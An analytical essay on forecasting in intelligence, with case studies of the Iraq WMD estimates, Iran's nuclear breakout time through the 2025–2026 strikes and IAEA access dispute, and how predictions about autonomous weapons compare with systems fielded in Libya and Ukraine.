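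In the spring of 2003, American forces in Iraq found two trailers fitted with tanks and pipes. The CIA and DIA identified them as mobile biological weapons plants, but the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers made hydrogen for weather balloons.

Curveball and Pasechnik both claimed to be insiders, and both described a hidden biological programme to people who already believed in one. Both stories were plausible, so plausibility could not have helped analysts tell which was true. However, specialists in several fields questioned Pasechnik for months, and other insiders and site visits later supported his account.

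### Reasonable but overconfident, or bent by politics?

The political scientist Robert Jervis reviewed the official inquiries in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006). He argued that the agencies reasonably inferred that Iraq had active programmes, but were much too certain of it. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, hidden a large nuclear programme and obstructed inspectors, and it was hard to see why he would accept years of sanctions if he had nothing to hide. Better analysis would have made the judgment less certain, but probably would not have reversed it.

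The Commission largely agrees. It does not fault the agencies for starting with the hypothesis that Iraq still had weapons, but finds that it "hardened into a presumption". The tubes are an exception to Jervis's defence, because the Commission thinks an even-handed reading of the evidence available in 2002 would have pointed to rockets.

Jervis also warns about hindsight in *The mother of all post-mortems* (2017), a review of Britain's Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq War. He writes that few people would have noticed the agencies' excessive certainty if the weapons had existed. Sverdlovsk supports his point, since the agencies' explanation of the deaths there was partly wrong and hardly anyone has criticized them for it.

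Critics reply that politics caused the error, which this account treats as an honest mistake. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a post by another political scientist, argues that an intelligence failure free of White House pressure can't explain the decision to invade. The public campaign for war began before the estimate was written, and neither the president nor his national security adviser read all of it at the time. This is a strong argument about why the war happened, but it doesn't establish why the estimate was wrong, since the estimate could have been wrong for unrelated reasons even if leaders ignored it.

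The Commission found no evidence that political pressure changed the analysts' judgments. The analysts all denied it, although people under pressure may not notice its effect or want to admit it. The timing is better evidence, because analysts believed by 1994 that Iraq meant to rebuild its nuclear programme, and the CIA had settled on centrifuges before the campaign for war began. The agencies also gave their governments some unwelcome answers. As Jervis notes, they judged correctly that Saddam had minimal ties to terrorists and that Iraq would be very hard to govern after his removal.

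Politics better explains what happened later. Jervis finds it puzzling that neither American nor British intelligence reconsidered its estimates in the last month before the war, when Iraq was finally cooperating and inspectors were finding no programmes. From his research on the American side, he conjectures that by the end of 2002 intelligence officers had realized that war would come whatever they wrote, and had essentially stopped doing serious and unbiased work. Leaders also have reasons to discourage doubt. In The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence*, Jervis observes that presidents need intelligence to sell a policy to the public, and need to believe in the policy themselves to sleep at night.

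### When finding nothing looks like concealment

When civilian and military work look alike, an analyst's starting belief largely determines the conclusion, and can do so even when the evidence points the other way. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a country without a secret centrifuge programme is three times as likely to buy dual-use tubes as a country with one. After learning of a purchase, an analyst who began 80% sure of a programme would still put the chance at 57%, while one who began at 10% would put it at about 4%.

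Missing evidence causes even more trouble. In 1965 the CIA wrongly took its lack of information as a hint that the Soviet Union had no offensive biological programme. In 2002 it made the opposite error, explaining its lack of information on Iraq partly by Iraq's skill at hiding things.

A search that finds nothing should lower the probability that a programme exists if it had some chance of finding one, and should never raise it. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure of a secret programme, and each round of inspections has a 30% chance of discovering it if it exists. One empty round reduces the probability to 74%, three reduce it to 58%, and six to 32%, provided that the rounds are independent and not repeat visits to the same places. If the analyst believes that the concealment is perfect, the probability stays at 80% however many rounds find nothing.

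Silence can be evidence of concealment when an innocent government would have spoken. The Soviet authorities usually announced natural epidemics, so their silence about Sverdlovsk was some evidence of an accident. Iraq was harder to judge because it had lied so often that analysts could learn very little from another incomplete answer.

Gaps in Iraq's records were especially easy to misread. *An initial assessment of Iraq's WMD declaration* (2002), by Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, compared Iraq's December 2002 declaration with a list of unaccounted-for weapons and materials that included over 30,000 special munitions. Such gaps could mean that Iraq was hiding weapons or that it had destroyed them without keeping proper records. Iraq had in fact destroyed its chemical and biological weapons, and only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of the decisions. The American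 analysts had, in the Commission's words, "shifted the burden of proof" by requiring Iraq to show that it no longer had weapons.

Analysts can rely less on their starting beliefs if they look for facts that would differ between the two explanations. At Sverdlovsk, the map of the victims was such a fact, but foreign scientists could not draw it until Russia let them into the city in 1992. For the tubes, the distinguishing fact was the dimensions of Iraq's existing rocket, which the Department of Energy had published fourteen months before the estimate.

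## Iran: how far breakout time and other signs predict a decision to build

For years, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measured Iran's enriched uranium and counted its centrifuges. Outsiders therefore knew fairly well what the country could do and disagreed mainly about what its leaders had decided. In Iraq before the 2003 war, by contrast, intelligence agencies disagreed about whether there was a nuclear programme at all. This makes Iran a favourable case for testing whether measurements of capability can predict a decision to build a bomb.

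### What goes into a breakout estimate

Breakout time is the estimated time a state would need, after deciding to build a bomb, to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one. It depends on how much uranium the state has, how enriched it already is, and how fast the state's centrifuges can enrich it further.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium about 90%. Engineers measure the effort of getting from one to the other in separative work units (SWU). Suppose a plant turns $F$ kilograms of uranium at enrichment $f$ into $P$ kilograms at the higher enrichment $p$, with $T$ kilograms left over at the lower enrichment $t$. The work is

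$$S = P\,V(p) + T\,V(t) - F\,V(f), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

and the breakout time is roughly $S$ divided by the plant's capacity. Here are the results for 25 kilograms at 90%, a common round figure for one bomb, with two invented plants:

| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work | Plant of 5,000 SWU a year | Plant of 500 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.7% | 5,500 kg | 4,800 SWU | 50 weeks | almost 10 years |
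| Reactor fuel, 3.67% | 750 kg | 1,300 SWU | 14 weeks | 2.6 years |
| Highly enriched, 60% | 44 kg | 56 SWU | 4 days | 6 weeks |

(The leftover uranium contains 0.3%, 0.7% and 20% uranium-235.) A state that holds uranium at 60% has about 1% of the enrichment work left, and a plant small enough to hide could finish it in weeks. Published estimates are longer than the calculated time because operators also need time to reconnect the centrifuges, and they lose some material in the process.

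A usable weapon takes longer because, after enriching the uranium, the builders must turn it from a gas into metal, shape a core, surround it with explosives that compress it evenly, and add a source of neutrons to start the chain reaction. How long that takes depends on the weapon they want. Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, distinguishes a bomb that would be hard to put on a missile but might still deter an attacker from a warhead small enough for a long-range missile. The first would be much quicker to build.

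Both figures count from the day someone gives the order to build, so they don't show whether or when that order will come. Breakout time could stay at two weeks for a decade without anyone giving the order. Other governments can use breakout time to judge how quickly they would have to notice and react.

### The 2007 estimate changed its view of intent and kept its dates

American analysts have forecast an Iranian bomb since the 1970s. Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, quotes an estimate from 1974, when Iran was an American ally. The analysts wrote that if the shah was still alive in the mid-1980s and other countries, particularly India, had gone ahead with weapons, there was "no doubt Iran will follow suit". A revolution overthrew the shah in 1979 and he died the next year, so the forecast cannot be tested.

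In August 2002 a dissident group revealed two undisclosed nuclear sites in Iran, one of them an enrichment plant at Natanz. The agencies judged in May 2005 that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons, and a draft of a new estimate repeated this in June 2007. Then new intelligence arrived. Analysts checked whether it was Iranian disinformation, decided that it was not, and changed their judgment of Iran's intentions that November. Their dates hardly moved:

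| | May 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Determined to develop weapons (high confidence) | Halted weapons work in autumn 2003 (high confidence) and had not restarted by mid-2007 (moderate confidence); present intention unknown |
| Earliest date | Enough bomb material by about 2010, with faster progress than so far | Enough bomb material by late 2009, but very unlikely |
| Likely date | A weapon no earlier than the early to middle 2010s | Enough bomb material between 2010 and 2015 |

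The agencies defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret enrichment. A footnote excluded the declared enrichment at Natanz, although that plant would largely determine how soon Iran could have a bomb. The agencies also judged that Iran was at least keeping open the option of building a weapon. They were distinguishing intentions from capabilities, which a Carnegie Endowment analysis called a fundamental tenet of threat assessment, but public discussion focused on the finding that the work had stopped and overlooked the rest.

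The estimate has held up well. Treverton found that senior officials kept repeating its conclusions until at least early 2012, and that later information tended to confirm them. Its dates also look right, since by 2015 American officials believed Iran could make enough material for a bomb within months.

The agencies took about four years to discover that the work had stopped, and they were not sure they would quickly notice if it started again. They attributed the halt mainly to international pressure after the exposure of Iran's secret sites. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, pointed out that American troops had just occupied two of Iran's neighbours when the work stopped. If Iran stopped because it feared an invasion, as he implied, that is relevant to how it might respond to bombing.

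### Breakout time shrank and the judgment of intent did not change

In a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran accepted a 3.67% limit on uranium enrichment and a cap on its stockpile. The Obama administration said this would lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching to 60%. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that the breakout time was about 12 days. In July 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken put it at one or two weeks.

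Breakout time had fallen by a factor of about thirty, yet the agencies still saw no decision to build a weapon. In January 2012 they did not know whether Iran eventually would decide to build one. USIP's *2024 U.S. Intelligence Report on Iran* summarizes their view in March 2024 that Iran had no weapon, was running more centrifuges, had restricted the IAEA's monitoring, and used its programme to gain leverage in negotiations. This use helps explain why breakout time was such a poor guide, since a government that enriches uranium to bargain will shorten its breakout time whenever it wants a concession, whether or not it wants a bomb.

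Iran's case shows that breakout time can fall from a year to two weeks without a detectable decision to build a weapon. But this is one country over a few years, so a short breakout time may still add to the risk.

### Spring 2025: the same uranium and two conclusions

American intelligence agencies published their annual assessment on 25 March 2025. They judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorized the programme he suspended in 2003, though pressure on him to do so had probably grown (Tollast, *US intelligence says Iran not building nuclear bomb*, 2025). They also described the erosion of a decades-old taboo against discussing nuclear weapons, according to Iran Times. The director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that such talk was encouraging those in Tehran who wanted a bomb (Iran International,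 *US sees Iran's advocates of nuclear arms emboldened*, 2025). NDTV reported that she also called Iran's uranium stockpile "unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons".

US intelligence agencies were watching for an order from Khamenei, so they still concluded that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon even though several signs had worsened. FDD (2025), a Washington institute that favours a hard line on Iran, considered this conclusion noteworthy because the agencies had written in 2024 that Iran's activities "better position it to produce a nuclear device, if it chooses to do so". The two statements are compatible, since Iran could become more able to build a weapon without starting to build one.

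When Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, its military said it had intelligence that Iran had made concrete progress on components for a bomb. Israel published little of that intelligence, so outsiders can't judge how strong it was.

The two governments agreed about the uranium, which the IAEA had measured, but disagreed about what Iran's scientists were doing and what it meant. Both could have been right, because scientists can reduce the time needed to build a bomb without an order to build one. Such work is also hard to interpret. In 2007, the American agencies had noted that Iran was still doing research with commercial and conventional military uses, and that some of this research would also be of limited use for a nuclear weapon.

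Breakout time probably affected the decision to attack more than it affected either side's view of Khamenei's intent. A government that expects only days or weeks between an order to build a bomb and having the material for it may decide that waiting for evidence of the order is too risky. It will then act on capability, even if it agrees that capability is weak evidence of intent.

### What the bombing did to the evidence

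The campaign of June 2025, which the United States joined, lasted 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. On 28 February 2026 the two countries went to war with Iran again, and the first strikes killed Khamenei. His son Mojtaba succeeded him. Each input to the forecast became harder to observe:

| | Before June 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium at 60% | About 440 kg, by IAEA calculation | Amount and location unverified |
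| Enrichment capacity | Centrifuges at known plants | Known plants wrecked; some centrifuges moved; one plant never inspected |
| Supreme leader | Known for decades, apparently hesitant | Out of sight, apparently keener on a bomb |

In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. This reflects gaps in the agency's knowledge and isn't evidence that Iran has diverted anything. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency is particularly worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing started. They still don't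 know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material.

Most experts think the uranium enriched to 60% is still near Isfahan. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, a private group in Washington, that 265 to 287 kilograms may be buried there, with up to 80 kilograms at Fordow and the rest at Natanz. Most of the uranium is gas in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. American agencies reportedly believe that Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening.

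By the arithmetic above, one bomb needs about 44 of the 440 kilograms. To be sure that nobody has taken enough for a bomb, inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of the stock, and they can currently account for none of it. The uncertainty about centrifuges is at least as large. Iran's breakout time could be six weeks if it has a hidden plant of 500 SWU a year, but if it has no working plant, it must build one first. A single published figure for Iran's breakout time would now mostly reflect a guess about which is true.

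### What the refusal of inspections is worth as a sign

The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, the first referral in 20 years. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month but none of the bombed sites. The visit took place on 12–15 September, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

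Iran's refusal to admit inspectors may be only weak evidence that it is building a bomb, because a state that expected another attack might also keep them out for fear that their findings would help to plan it. Iran told the IAEA that inspections could not resume while President Trump was threatening its nuclear facilities, and it asked the agency to protect its information after the American military offered up to $20 million for tips about the programme. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Iran would refuse access 95% of the time if it were building a weapon and 80% of the time if it were not. An analyst who put the chance of a weapons effort at 20% before the refusal should raise it to about 23%. The refusal harms forecasting much more by removing evidence that could have settled the question.

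Reports that nothing has happened are also weaker evidence than they used to be. Zeale (2026) reports Gabbard's testimony in March 2026 that Iran had lost its programme in 2025 and made no effort to rebuild it. In October the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, saw no indication that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. Satellites can show construction at a known site, so these reports are good evidence against open rebuilding. They are very weak evidence against a small plant in a tunnel, which Iran would have more reason to build after two bombing campaigns.

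Signs that point towards a decision to build are no clearer. Asharq Al-Awsat's *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع* describes satellite pictures, published in late November 2026, of a fortified complex being built unusually fast inside a mountain at Behjatabad, 62 kilometres from Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security considers its purpose unclear. It could be for missiles, but the institute writes that a nuclear purpose cannot be ruled out. In the American intelligence agencies' 2007 glossary, "cannot rule out" is used only for something unlikely but serious enough to mention.

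### From calculated latency to calculated ambiguity

Zamirirad (2026), in *Irans Nukleardoktrin im Wandel*, an analysis of Iran's nuclear doctrine for a German research institute, describes a move from calculated latency to calculated ambiguity. Latency is useful for bargaining only if others believe Iran could build a bomb. Iran did not have to prove this itself, because foreign governments could see every new kilogram of uranium enriched to 60% in the IAEA's quarterly reports. Ambiguity depends on others not knowing where the uranium is or whether centrifuges are running, so that an enemy has to allow for the possibility of a bomb even if Iran has done nothing.

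Under latency, Iran wanted outsiders to see its capability, so forecasters could track it and had to guess only at intent. Under ambiguity they have to guess at both, and the two guesses are no longer independent, because an analyst who believes that Iran wants a bomb will also tend to believe it has a hidden plant.

It is harder to tell how much of the ambiguity is calculated. Bombing buried the material, so Iran would have trouble fully accounting for it even if it wanted to. Iran's behaviour once the danger recedes would be better evidence. Its deputy foreign minister has made access to the damaged sites conditional on a permanent end to the war and the fulfilment of Iran's other demands. If the fighting ends on terms Iran accepts and it still hides the stock, the ambiguity is probably policy, whereas letting inspectors in would make fear of attack the better explanation.

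Ambiguity is also dangerous for the state that practises it, as the gaps in Iraq's weapons records were for Iraq.

### Did the attacks make a bomb more likely?

Some think the war has made Iran more likely to build a bomb, because it stopped short of building one and its enemies attacked it anyway. *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, cites an October 2025 television interview in which Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Khamenei, discussed his time as defence minister and said that if he could go back to the 1990s, he would support developing a bomb. By September 2026, Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggested that Iran's own case for weaponization might be growing. Press TV's *CIA assessment admits US aggression against Iran has failed* (2026) cites American assessments that strikes are unlikely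 to make Iran give up its nuclear programme, though Press TV is Iran's state broadcaster and has an interest in publicizing that conclusion.

The intelligence on the new leader seems to support this side. Mint's *US-Iran war*, relaying the same New York Times report of July 2026, says that American agencies believe Mojtaba Khamenei is much more interested in a nuclear weapon than his father was. But most of that intelligence dates from before the war, so it can't show that the war changed his mind. If it is accurate, the attack mattered because it killed a leader who was reluctant to build a bomb and brought to power one who was already less reluctant. The 2007 estimate explicitly assumed that Iran's leadership would keep much the same goals and structure, and the judgment of March 2025 depended even more heavily on one man's reluctance.

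Those who doubt that Iran will build a weapon can point to its conduct. As of July 2026, American officials had seen no significant move to restart the nuclear programme, although Iran had put some centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, an underground complex thought to be too deep for conventional bombs to reach. Iran also reaffirmed in a memorandum with the United States that it would not acquire or develop nuclear weapons, though both governments have since broken the agreement. If Kissinger was right, fear of American force already stopped Iranian weapons work in 2003.

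Part of this dispute comes from combining two probabilities, that Iran decides to build a bomb and that it succeeds if it tries. In an invented example, Iran before the attacks had a 5% chance of deciding to build within a year and a 90% chance of then succeeding, for an overall risk of 4.5%. After the attacks, the chance of a decision was 20% and the chance of success 25%, for an overall risk of 5%. Critics of the bombing would be right that it quadrupled the chance of a decision, and defenders would be right that it greatly reduced Iran's ability to build a bomb, but the overall risk would have barely changed. That risk would rise later if Iran repaired its plants faster than its leaders lost interest in a bomb.

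The damage to the plants is well documented. The change in intent is plausible, but it rests on old intelligence about a man who has not appeared in public since the war began. Public evidence for both claims is stronger than for any particular numbers.

### When a warning leads to a strike

Trump said in September 2026 that Iran had been "very close" to obtaining a nuclear weapon. Suppose someone had forecast in May 2025 that Iran would build a bomb by the end of 2026 unless somebody stopped it. If Iran has no bomb by then, the forecaster can credit the bombing, and a critic can reply that Iran was never going to build one. If Iran builds one later, the forecaster can claim to have been right about its intentions, and the critic can blame the attack. No outcome can settle the argument, because nobody can observe what Iran would have done if left alone.

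Reassuring forecasts are easier to score than alarming ones. Goodman and Bowen (2008), in *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"*, observed that the 2007 estimate removed any grounds for military action for the foreseeable future. This forecast affected the outcome too, because, as the journalist David Sanger noted, it paradoxically relieved the pressure that, according to the agencies, had made Iran stop. But for more than seventeen years afterwards, there was no foreign bombing campaign against Iran's nuclear plants. Inspectors and spies were watching, so a secret programme would have had many chances to come to light. When governments act on an alarming forecast, they cut that period of observation short. An analyst whose false alarms always prompt an attack before they can be tested may therefore never be visibly wrong.

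Attacks also distort the statistical record. Suppose 20 states are under watch, of which four have a 50% chance of building a weapon and sixteen have a 5% chance. Without intervention, an average of 2.8 of the 20 will build one, or 14%. If other governments stop the four dangerous states by bombing them, the average falls to 0.8 of the 20, or 4%. Excluding those four from the data gives 0.8 of 16, or 5%. Either way, a researcher estimating the base rate from this record would get about a third of the rate expected without intervention.

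Some narrower claims can still be checked. For example, documents or defectors may reveal whether Iran was making bomb components in the spring of 2025. The invasion of Iraq gave investigators access to sites, files and scientists, so they could establish within two years that the pre-war estimate was wrong. Air strikes do not give investigators such access, and in Iran they have so far reduced it.

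Another warning may soon have the same result. *President Trump Just Got Handed a Warning from Israel* (tuzarapost, 2026), a newsletter that relays American newspaper reports, says the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service briefed American officials on Iran's nuclear programme in November 2026 and urged new strikes. CBS News' *Iran War Updates* reported at the end of that month that Trump had suggested he would give Iran until the new year to agree to a peace deal. If inspectors return first and find the 440 kilograms, they can at least test the claim that Iran has diverted some of it.

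## Autonomous weapons: predictions compared with what armies fielded

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has switched it on. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 for roughly this definition. These weapons are the clearest case so far of states turning AI capability into arms. In Iran, outsiders could measure the uranium but didn't know what the leaders had decided. With autonomous weapons, experts still disagree about when the first attack took place, even though armies have been fighting in plain view.

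The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a similar definition and explains that the user does not choose the specific target or the precise time and place of the attack. The weapon carries a "target profile", a general description of a type of target, and attacks when its sensors find a match. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the ICRC's 2021 statement.

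### Predictions from 2015 to 2021

On 28 July 2015, AI researchers released an open letter about autonomous weapons at a scientific conference. Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) lists 34,378 signatures. The researchers wrote that deploying such weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades", in practice if not in law. In the copy from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015), their example was an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them. They did not count cruise missiles, or drones whose pilots make all the targeting decisions, as autonomous weapons.

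This forecast is about capability, so it would be correct if everyone could build such a weapon but nobody did. It has no end date and doesn't specify a country.

In *We're on the brink of an artificial intelligence arms race* (June 2016), Kaspersen argued that the parts for an autonomous weapon already existed. A gun, a quadcopter, a good camera and face-recognition software only slightly better than the best available could in theory make a machine that hunts particular people in a crowd. If so, the main things left to forecast were who would put the parts together and when. Kaspersen thought legitimate armies might refuse a weapon that was only 80% ready, while a group such as ISIS would happily use one.

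*Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a 2021 article from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), similarly predicted that the first users would be actors willing to try highly imperfect weapons, rather than the rich, cautious states that led in the technology.

The ICRC gave the most specific warning in a 2021 statement. It said autonomous weapons were tightly constrained at the time, with armies using them mostly against military objects, for short periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. But it saw military interest in using them against more kinds of target, over larger areas, in cities and with less supervision.

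### Weapons that fired by themselves in the 1980s

The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980, can detect and shoot at an incoming missile without human approval. Israel developed the Harpy in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. Soldiers launch it from the ground toward an area, where it can circle for up to nine hours and dive onto any source of radar signals it detects.

The Harpy selects and engages targets without human intervention, and it is neither a cruise missile nor a piloted drone. If the 2015 letter is read literally, the weapons it describes as years away were already about thirty years old. Kaspersen called the Harpy the clearest case of a system already in use. But a loose enough definition also covers land mines, which nobody in this debate is trying to forecast.

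The use of image recognition to select targets was new in the 2010s. Zak Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, points out that a Harpy won't attack a child walking down the street, because the child isn't carrying a high-powered radar, but image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier.

### Libya, March 2020

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on the civil war in Libya reported that, a year earlier, forces of the Tripoli government had hunted down retreating convoys with remotely piloted drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at a target and explodes. The panel said the Kargu-2's users had programmed it to attack without a data link to an operator.

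The passage went unnoticed until an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that May, fourteen months after the attack. Headlines then announced the age of killer robots, but there are several reasons for doubt:

- The claim comes from a single confidential source, which the panel cited in a footnote, according to Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode*.
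- The word "or" leaves open which weapons did the hunting.
- The panel did not say for certain that any autonomous weapon killed someone, as Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes.
- Howitzers and long-range missiles were also firing in the same battle, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

Statements from the manufacturer, STM, don't help much, because a company has a commercial reason to exaggerate autonomy in a brochure and a political reason to play it down after a UN report. STM advertised onboard software that could respond to vehicles and people, but its chief executive later denied that the drone attacks autonomously and said that an operator presses a button, according to EurAsian Times.

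Kallenborn read the panel's report on Libya as strongly implying that the Kargu-2 was used autonomously, but he also said in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) that nobody knew whether it had attacked people that way. Witnesses could not have settled the question, because a Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not it is operating autonomously. UNIDIR thinks the weapon probably fell somewhere between automatic and autonomous, and that more technical detail might not have produced a clearer answer. Any forecast that depended on the Libyan case would therefore still be unresolved.

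### The last 500 metres in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine rely on small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots fly using video from an onboard camera. Jamming cuts the radio link, often just before impact, so engineers developed software that can finish the flight without the pilot.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of one such drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1. The pilot steers it toward an old car, marks the car on his screen, sees a red flash confirming the lock, and lets go of the control stick. A small computer on the drone then flies it into the target, covering up to the last 500 metres. Dozens of Ukrainian units use this model.

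CSIS reports that this kind of software raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. A unit now often needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, which is about what those percentages imply. New operators can learn the automated functions in a day or less.

Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with machine vision in March 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. That year they began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine built. In Breaking Defense (2025), the CSIS analyst Kateryna Bondar estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million drones.

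Ukraine probably did not achieve that ambition. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*, looking back on 2025, reports that most drones still needed a person to fly them directly, and that fully human-controlled drones caused most of the casualties. But the use of AI guidance grew quickly. One semi-autonomous model, the Bumblebee, had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by the spring of 2025. By August 2026 many Ukrainian drones could lock onto a target, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield* (Kakissis, 2026) cites a manufacturer's figure that Ukraine expected to build more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, so even a modest share with AI guidance would be a large number.

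A lock-on drone isn't autonomous in the ICRC's sense, because the pilot has chosen the target. The Hornet, which Ukraine uses against supply vehicles far behind the front, is harder to classify. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) cites a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, who says that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets toward a rough area over 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto military targets as they find them. But a former Ukrainian drone operator told Business Insider, according to El HuffPost, that people still play a significant part in choosing targets for every system in use, and that the Hornet has a satellite link to its operator. Both may be right if crews sometimes use the link and sometimes lose it, but outsiders can't tell how often each happens.

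### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student. The New York Times reported seven weeks later that software had guided the drone. Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă* summarizes that report in detail. Russian operators had sent the drone to the petrol station, and once it was near, the software picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks of a type it had been trained to recognize.

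The evidence is much better than in Libya because investigators had the wreckage. They found a small commercial Nvidia computer and no antenna. Neither finding alone shows that the drone selected its own targets, since a drone without an antenna might be flying to fixed coordinates, and a drone with a good computer might use it only for navigation. The two together are stronger evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 5% of Russian drones of this kind select their own targets, and 90% of those have no antenna, compared with 5% of the others. Finding no antenna then raises the probability that a drone selects its own targets from 5% to about 49%. If 90% of self-targeting drones without antennas have the computer, compared with 10% of other drones without antennas, finding the computer as well raises the probability to about 90%.

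Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. It was probably not the first use of such a system. Ukrainian intelligence had already described another Russian model, the V2U, that uses the same family of Nvidia computers to select targets, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

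The strike closely fits the ICRC's 2021 warning, since the drone attacked a civilian site in a city with nobody able to intervene. It also partly supports the predictions about who would go first. UNIDIR and Kaspersen expected the first users to be willing to use unreliable weapons, and Russia used an experimental one that missed its apparent target. However, Russia is a major military power, not a militia or terrorist group.

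According to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, Russian forces struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December 2026. Some recent Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Others are autonomous only in that they can navigate without satellites, so the term "autonomous guidance" doesn't show which kind hit the city.

### Software that proposes targets

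Some military AI analyses intelligence rather than controlling weapons. In April 2017 the US Department of Defense set up Project Maven, which used image-recognition software to pick out possible targets in large quantities of surveillance data. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* also names two Israeli systems, Gospel and Lavender, which draw on satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage. Israel used both in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023.

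A person approves each strike these systems propose, so they fall outside Directive 3000.09's definition of an autonomous weapon. But they may contribute to more deaths than any drone described above, since one system can supply targets for a whole air force. Approval is also a weak safeguard if the person has only seconds to check the proposal. A forecaster who watched only for weapons that fire by themselves would have missed these systems.

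### How the definition moves the date

| What counts as the event | Earliest good candidate | Date | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weapon attacks a type of object without approval | Phalanx, Harpy | 1980s | Whether reacting to a missile or a radar signal counts as selecting a target |
| AI selects a target and a person approves the attack | Project Maven | 2017 at the earliest | Whether this is a weapon at all |
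| Software flies a drone into a target that a person marked | Ukrainian FPV drones | 2024 | Heat-seeking missiles did something similar decades earlier |
| Image recognition selects the target and the weapon attacks without approval | Kargu-2, or the drone in Zaporizhzhia | March 2020 or July 2026 | Libya depends on one anonymous source |
| The same, with a person as the selected target | Kargu-2 | March 2020, unconfirmed | Nobody has shown that it happened |
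| A weapon receives a goal and plans the whole mission | None | Not yet | The V2U may be close |

The last row follows CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The paper holds that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. The three people in Zaporizhzhia don't belong in the row about people, because the software was apparently looking for propane tanks. The row above it could have an earlier date if the V2U or the Hornet selected targets on its own before July 2026.

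The 2015 letter's forecast was reasonably accurate under the fourth definition. If the Kargu-2 worked as the UN panel described, the forecast came true in under five years. If only Zaporizhzhia counts, the first use came almost eleven years after the letter, although the capability must have existed earlier. There is still no confirmed case of the letter's own example, a quadcopter that hunts people.

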